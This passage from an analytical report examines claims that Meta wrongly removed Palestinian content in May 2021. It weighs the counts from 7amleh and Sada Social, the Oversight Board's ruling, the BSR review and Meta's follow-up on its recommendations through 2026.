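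7amleh also went beyond its count to suggest causes. It said the Cyber Unit was likely behind many of the cases, but it did not link any particular case to a request from the unit. Doing so would have been difficult because users did not learn who had requested a removal. In their statement to the UN, the Association for Progressive Communications and 7amleh also suggested that Facebook might be using emergency measures like those it had used in Myanmar and Sri Lanka. This was partly right. BSR later confirmed that Meta had reduced the visibility of repeatedly reshared posts, although 7amleh had suspected a change in how Facebook detected and removed content.

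### Later totals and Sada Social's count

7amleh's total for May rose after the report came out. In a review of its work in the first half of 2021, 7amleh counted more than 668 reports for the month, but this included reports of incitement as well as censorship. Arab News' *How Palestinian-Israeli conflict changed the way social media firms deal with content* (2021) put the total at more than 700 cases, 500 of them between 6 and 19 May. The later totals are probably higher mostly because they cover the whole month and include incitement, so they do not show that the original count was too low.

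The same review by 7amleh describes a question it submitted to the European Union, citing over 600 cases of censorship between 6 and 19 May. This later figure is harder to reconcile because it is about 100 more than 7amleh had published for those dates. 7amleh argued that the number showed "a deliberate effort" by the companies, working with Israeli authorities. A larger number of reports would not show intent either, since a faulty filter can produce hundreds of them.

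Sada Social, the other Palestinian group collecting cases, reached a similar total with a very different distribution. Jerusalem24's *770 violations during May and the Center sues Facebook* reports more than 770 cases:

| Platform | 7amleh, 6 to 18 or 19 May | Sada Social, all of May |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 179 | 350 |
| Instagram | 250 | 100 |
| Twitter | 55 | 250 |
| TikTok | 4 | 50 |
| WhatsApp | not in this count | 20 |
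| YouTube | not in this count | 10 |

Instagram made up half of 7amleh's cases but only about 13 percent of Sada Social's. Sada Social's longer counting period is unlikely to explain the difference, because Sada Social counted fewer Instagram cases in a month than 7amleh did in two weeks. The two groups were probably reaching different people, so we can't determine from either group's distribution which platform removed the most Palestinian content. We also can't add the totals together, since a user could report the same suspension to both groups. Sada Social saw the same pattern of reversals at Twitter, where it recovered more than 130 suspended accounts.

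### Checks by outsiders

Human Rights Watch examined some of the evidence itself and published its findings in October 2021. Its clearest examples were the three posts that Instagram had removed as hate speech and later restored. It also reviewed screenshots from users who could not post, livestream or like other people's posts, and four screenshots showing limits on the al-Aqsa hashtag or on posts about demonstrations at the mosque.

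On this basis Human Rights Watch concluded that Facebook had wrongfully removed and suppressed content, but wrote that it could not determine whether every reported restriction was unjustified. It had no access to the underlying data, and Meta declined to discuss particular accounts, citing privacy. Human Rights Watch quoted 7amleh's 500 cases without checking each one, so its report confirms that wrongful removals happened but not how many there were, which is why it called for an independent investigation.

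A later study came closer to testing whether removed posts had broken Facebook's rules. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) analyzed 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted. The researchers began collecting them on 23 May 2021 through a form posted on one researcher's Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers. Ten Arab annotators, who were not told that Facebook had removed the posts, judged each one against a translated summary of Facebook's rules. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53 percent of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33 percent. Fewer than seven agreed on the rest.

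The 53 percent should not be read as Facebook's error rate, because this sample was also self-selected, the posts did not all have to date from May, and only 4 percent of the responses came from people in Palestine. About 41 percent of the posts also concerned Palestinian resistance groups and their leaders, including Hamas, and Meta's dangerous organizations policy barred praise for Hamas regardless of the annotators' views. The annotators saw no violation in a prayer for Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, but Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have seen it as support for terrorism. In such cases, the annotators may have disagreed with the policy more than with how Facebook applied it.

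The annotators did, however, readily find violations in posts attacking Jews, Indians or Arab atheists. The study therefore gives some support to both sides, because many of the deleted posts looked harmless to Arab readers and a substantial minority did appear to break the rules. Magdy and colleagues had no Hebrew posts or non-Arab annotators for comparison, so they could not test for unequal treatment either.

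### Incitement against Arabs and Palestinians

7amleh also accused the platforms of leaving up Hebrew posts that they should have removed. Through the same form, it documented more than 40 cases of incitement or hate speech on WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and Telegram. Messages called for killing or burning Arabs. According to 7amleh, group members organized attacks in Haifa, Acre, Jaffa and Lod, then shared photographs of the victims to encourage more attacks. 7amleh reported some of the material and got part of it removed, including several Telegram groups.

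The messages 7amleh reproduced are plainly calls to violence, but its claims about their consequences are less certain. 7amleh said in its press release that online incitement had led to the killing of two Palestinians, while its report in French referred to several. Neither document traced a killing to a particular group or message.

These cases are also a poor comparison for the removals on Facebook and Instagram, because WhatsApp encrypts its messages and Meta cannot scan them as it scans public posts. Meta's failure to find a violent WhatsApp group does not show that its software moderated Hebrew posts on Facebook less strictly.

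For public posts, 7amleh relied on a separate study of Hebrew conversations between 6 and 21 May. 7amleh's *Index of Racism and Incitement* (2021) found racism, insults or incitement in 183,000 of 1,090,000 conversations about Arabs and Palestinians by matching labels and words. It classed 29 percent of the 183,000, or about 53,000 conversations, as incitement to violence. The sources included blogs and forums as well as social media, according to The Independent's *Violent speech against Palestinians escalated as Israel assaulted Gaza, new report claims*.

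7amleh emphasized a 15-fold increase in violent speech compared with the same period in 2020. Much of this increase probably reflects Israelis writing more about Arabs during a war. About 17 percent of conversations were abusive, compared with the one in ten posts that 7amleh had reported for 2020 as a whole, which is a serious but far smaller rise. The index also does not measure how much of this material the platforms removed, which a comparison with the Palestinian cases would need. Around 85 percent of the abusive content was on Twitter, so the index has less to do with Meta than 7amleh's criticism of Facebook might suggest.

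## From joint campaigns to an outside review, and what Meta changed

Neither 7amleh nor the outsiders who checked its evidence could see Meta's data, so they could not compare how the company treated Arabic and Hebrew posts. Rights groups pressed Meta to open its records from the first days of the crisis. Meta eventually let a consultancy examine some of them and has since reported on what it changed.

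### The joint campaigns

On 7 May, 7amleh and other groups called on Facebook and Twitter to restore the missing posts and accounts, investigate the removals and publish detailed figures on the Cyber Unit's requests. The copy of their statement on the website of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, lists 23 signatories, though sources differ on the number. The groups wrote that the companies had given users no explanation, although Instagram had publicly blamed a bug the day before.

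On 31 May 7amleh (2021) announced a letter to Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer. 7amleh said it was joining 40 organizations, but the list has 47 names. They asked Meta to stop censoring Palestinians and to explain how it applied its rules to Palestinians, Jews, Israelis and Zionists. They also wanted it to cut ties with the Cyber Unit, preserve and share its data on removals, and let independent researchers examine removed posts. They argued that Meta's many restorations indicated that the company was "perhaps voluntarily agreeing" to takedowns the Cyber Unit recommended. The restorations don't show this, because a restored post suggests only that Meta made a mistake, which a classifier, a contractor or another user's report could have caused.

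The #StopSilencingPalestine campaign followed in June. ARTICLE 19 joined 16 other organizations and more than 50 artists, journalists and human rights defenders in making five demands:

- a full, independent and public audit of moderation concerning Israel and Palestine
- complete figures on Israeli government requests, both legal and voluntary
- disclosure of where Meta used automation, including error rates
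- publication of its lists of dangerous groups and people
- a commitment to design its policies together with civil society

Meeting these demands would have produced much of the evidence that 7amleh's count lacked. In particular, the classifiers' error rates would have shown whether the software wrongly removed posts regularly or only rarely.

### The Oversight Board's ruling

On 14 September 2021 the Oversight Board ruled on a removal from the first day of the war. Its decision, *Shared Al Jazeera post*, gives a step-by-step account of the case. Most of the cases 7amleh collected lack such an account.

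On 10 May a Facebook user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared a news post from Al Jazeera's Arabic page. The post reported that the Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, had given Israeli forces an ultimatum to leave al-Aqsa Mosque and Sheikh Jarrah. The user added only "Ooh". Another user in Egypt reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it. When the user appealed, a routing error sent the post to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who did not speak Arabic, relied on an automated translation and also found a violation. Meta stopped the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for 30 days.

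Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout. Meta gives some high-profile accounts an extra layer of review to prevent mistakes. Al Jazeera's page had that protection, but ordinary users who shared its posts did not.

Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case. Meta could not explain the two reviewers' decisions because moderators do not have to record their reasons. The Board agreed that the removal was wrong but found the mistake understandable. Under the rules in force in May, Meta treated quoting a designated person as support unless the user explicitly showed another purpose, and users did not know how important it was to do so. People who shared news about Hamas without comment therefore risked a penalty even when moderators were trying to follow their instructions.

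The Board also asked how many official and unofficial requests Israel had made during the conflict, and how many Meta had granted. Meta replied that it had received no valid legal request about this post and declined to answer the rest. That reply does not cover the Cyber Unit's voluntary requests.

The Board recommended that Meta report on all government requests. It also called for an independent body, with no ties to either side, to examine whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. The examination was to include incitement against anyone, Israelis as well as Palestinians. Meta had to respond to these recommendations but could reject them.

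Meta commissioned a review from BSR, but it is unclear who or what persuaded it to. Meta says planning began before the Board's recommendation, without giving a date or a reason. The joint campaigns and the employees' open letter came early enough to have prompted the review, but Meta credits neither. The review was also narrower than the campaigners wanted. Meta chose a "rapid" exercise over a full human rights assessment so that it could start quickly, and BSR says in its disclaimer that nobody should consider the result an audit.

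### What BSR found

BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its conclusions in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analyzed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew content. BSR did not publish the data, which it said was not good enough for formal disclosure, so its report identifies which language fared worse without giving the size of the difference.

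BSR found that Meta over-enforced Arabic content more than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at significantly higher rates. Meta under-enforced Hebrew content more, largely because it had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before May. The finding on under-enforcement is less certain, because Meta had no measure of it and BSR had to rely on internal materials and interviews.

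BSR had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts in Israel and Palestine broke the rules, which limits what the per-user comparison can show. Suppose one removal in ten is a mistake in both languages, but Meta removes three times as many posts per Arabic speaker. Arabic speakers would then experience three times as many mistaken removals per person, even though the moderation was equally accurate. The extra mistakes would still burden them, but would not prove that Meta judged Arabic posts less carefully.

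BSR did have reasons to suspect lower accuracy in Arabic. Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the Palestinian dialect. Its Arabic classifiers were trained on reviewers' decisions, so they probably repeated the reviewers' errors. Hebrew is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand both the language and the context. The crisis made these problems worse because Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers, and on peak days the number of posts awaiting review increased as much as tenfold.

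The dangerous organizations policy added to the difference. Hamas governs Gaza, and the policy did not exempt praise for what a designated group did as a government, so Palestinians could not share some ordinary political opinions that Israelis could. Palestinians were also more likely to receive the policy's heavier penalties, whether or not the removal was correct. Civil society groups told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off its list, which BSR said could result in discrimination.

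BSR called these effects unintentional bias, meaning that seemingly neutral rules and systems harmed some people more than others. It found no evidence that Meta or individual employees intended to harm any group. BSR depended on interviews and on records that Meta supplied, so it could have missed deliberate acts. But the missing classifier, the dialect problems and the US terrorism lists are enough to explain the unequal treatment.

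Meta's mistakes also affected Israelis and Jews. BSR found that Meta had left up incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. Meta had also wrongly removed Israeli users' posts and restricted their accounts. Organizations that monitor antisemitism had recorded clearly antisemitic posts that Meta failed to remove, though BSR could not verify their data. Meta did not count hate speech by target, so it could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021.

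### The coalition's objections

7amleh and dozens of other groups welcomed the review but disputed two of its conclusions in a joint statement, which Human Rights Watch signed and published. They argued that Meta had known about the harm to Palestinians for years without acting, so that "the unintentional became intentional". The statement uses "intentional" in a different sense from BSR, which was asking whether Meta deliberately treated groups differently. The charge of neglect is serious even if Meta did not aim to harm Palestinians, and BSR's findings do not answer it.

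The coalition also said that BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. This criticism is fair, because the published review recommends that Meta disclose government requests but does not analyze their effect. But the coalition's own figures are too strong. It wrote that the Cyber Unit sends Meta tens of thousands of voluntary requests a year and that Meta has historically granted about 90 percent. The Supreme Court's figures are below 20,000 requests a year for all platforms combined, and the 90 percent rate also covers all platforms. The coalition may have been counting individual links.

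### Meta's record on the 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. In September 2022 Meta agreed to implement ten of them and parts of four more, and to study whether six others were feasible. It rejected one, a proposal to fund public research on what counterterrorism law should require of platforms. It added that its response was not an acceptance of BSR's findings. Meta (2024) and the final update of December 2025 give the later record:

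| Update | Implemented | In progress | No further action or updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

The number of recommendations Meta lists as complete rose from 10 to 16 in the last year, but Meta completed only two of those six in that period. It had finished the other four by September 2022 and has since moved them out of the last column. Meta graded its own progress and describes all 16 as "fully implemented", but it counts a recommendation as complete even if it has only partly carried out what it promised.

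Meta dealt quickly with the block list error that had hidden the al-Aqsa hashtag. By September 2022, it required experts to approve contractors' terms and had made internal teams responsible for maintaining the lists. The 2024 and 2025 updates do not report how these controls have worked. Meta had also launched a Hebrew classifier by September 2022, but it published no accuracy figures in its response and warned that classifiers are harder to keep accurate in less widely spoken languages.

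Meta took until November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, to launch a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to moderators who are likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the final update includes no before-and-after figures. The system should help with the dialect problem BSR identified if enough reviewers know Palestinian Arabic.

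In January 2024 Meta also revised its dangerous organizations policy, replacing the ban on "praise", which it had been told was too broad, with a ban on "glorification". It allowed more discussion of topics such as elections, peace agreements and human rights, and stopped giving strikes for some unclear references to violent events and ideologies. But Meta will not consider removing a group from its list while the United States designates it a terrorist organization, so Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine remain listed.

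Two of the recommendations Meta dropped in the final update concern problems that 7amleh and BSR had documented. BSR had asked Meta to tell users exactly how a post broke the rules. Meta said it already did so in the vast majority of cases and that other work had higher priority. It also gave up on measuring hate speech by the group it targets, citing limited resources, so it still lacks this way to track whether antisemitic or anti-Palestinian posts are becoming more common.

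### Government requests since the review

The one recommendation still in progress concerns government requests to remove posts under Meta's own rules. In 2021 Meta promised the Oversight Board five figures for each country: the number of requests, the number of posts they covered, and how many of those posts it removed under its rules, restricted under local law or left up. It has repeatedly postponed publishing them, and in December 2025 it gave no date. These figures would help explain the Cyber Unit's high approval rates, especially if Meta also let researchers see a sample of the posts.

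In 2025 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried an article alleging, based on leaked data, that every Israeli request after October 2023 used the same complaint text, whatever the post contained. Meta (2025) rejected the article's accusations of bias. It said it first checks a reported post against its own policies, then carries out a legal review and human rights due diligence if the post does not break them. Identical wording would suggest that Israel gave little reason for each request, but it would not show how carefully Meta checked the posts.

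Biddle (2026), in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*, used company records to report that during the 2026 war with Iran, Israel asked Meta to remove posts that supported Iran, opposed Israel or showed Iranian missile impacts. In some cases the State Attorney's Office cited only Meta's rules and did not claim that a post broke Israeli law. Meta granted some of the requests, on grounds that remain unclear, and did not answer when Biddle asked how many.

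Meta's rules can favor one side in such a war even if its reviewers apply them correctly. Meta designates Iran's Revolutionary Guard as dangerous, so a post supporting its missile strikes may break the rules. Users who praise the US or Israeli military face no equivalent ban. Meta may be right that it removes only what its policies or the law forbid, but that does not answer the complaint that the policies themselves are unequal.

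A Meta spokesperson told Biddle that "anyone is able to report content" and that Meta assesses every report by the same policies. Israel's Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument from the state in 2021. The 2026 records show that Meta was still removing posts in response to voluntary requests five years after May 2021, without providing the figures it had promised. They cannot show how many Palestinian posts Meta removed at Israel's request that month.

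### 7amleh's five-year study

In June 2026 7amleh published a much larger study of its own records, *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano 2026). In it, Fabio Cristiano, who teaches conflict studies at Utrecht University, analyzed 3,520 cases from Facebook and Instagram, dated from 1 January 2021 to 18 December 2025. Utrecht University says the study came out of a three-year partnership with 7amleh. Because 7amleh collected the cases and helped revise the draft, the study is not an independent check on the group's earlier claims.

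Users had submitted the cases through 7or, 7amleh's online reporting platform. The researchers coded each one by the rule involved, the penalty and Meta's reply, and studied selected cases in detail. Only 620 cases, or 17.6 percent, had screenshots showing both the penalty and the post. Another 1,809 had screenshots of the penalty alone, and 1,091 had none. So for most cases the researchers had no screenshot of the post and little basis for judging whether Meta had been wrong to act.

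The researchers could identify the rule in 1,144 cases. In 654 of those, or 57 percent, it was the dangerous organizations policy. Among journalists the share was 71 percent. This fits BSR's finding that the policy affected Palestinians especially heavily. 7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026) also states that in nearly 70 percent of cases Meta had not clearly told users which rule they had broken. The study does not establish this, because Meta may have named the rule to some users who did not attach a screenshot, and in other cases the researchers inferred the rule themselves.

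The study adds little about May 2021. It divides its data only at 7 October 2023, when the Hamas-led attack on Israel and the war in Gaza began, and gives no separate figures for 2021. It also does not state whether it includes the 429 Facebook and Instagram cases from 7amleh's original count. Those cases fall within its dates and would make up about 22 percent of the 1,938 cases before October 2023. But 7amleh collected them through a Google Form, and the study lists only 17 replies blaming the pandemic for delays, compared with 57 on Facebook alone in the 2021 count. Some of the older cases may be missing, or the researchers may have coded them differently. Adding the two totals could count the same cases twice.

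Cristiano argues that Meta's moderation became less accurate after October 2023. The study's summary reports that restored cases rose from 17 to 330, but those numbers include only cases in which Meta communicated clearly after an appeal. The overall restoration rate rose only from 24 to 30 percent. That October, Meta did lower the threshold at which its software stopped recommending borderline posts, which could have caused more mistakes. A higher restoration rate could also mean that Meta had become better at correcting mistakes.

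The share of 7amleh's appeals that Meta left unanswered fell from 59 percent before October 2023 to 32 percent afterwards. Meta says its later overhaul of the Trusted Partner channel sped up responses, but the study does not separate the periods before and after it.

There is also some evidence, though from few cases, that changing a rule helped. The study found 17 cases involving the word *shaheed*, and the researchers judged 12 of them wrongful. One was a post mourning the user's mother after an Israeli strike. In July 2024 Meta agreed to stop automatically treating the word as praise when people used it to refer to designated individuals. The study found no such cases from then until the end of 2025, compared with about seven expected at the earlier rate.

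The study's title refers to what Cristiano calls the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians from social media. The data cannot support the claim about intention. The cases were self-reported, as in 2021, and there is no comparable set of Israeli cases. Cristiano acknowledges that the study cannot show whether Meta was more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. The study has stronger evidence of repeated wrongful removals, because Meta reversed its decisions in more than 900 cases after 7amleh intervened.

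Neither the study nor 7amleh's press release includes a response from Meta. Kishtwari (2026) wrote in August, in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, that Novara Media had asked Meta for comment, but the article contains no reply.
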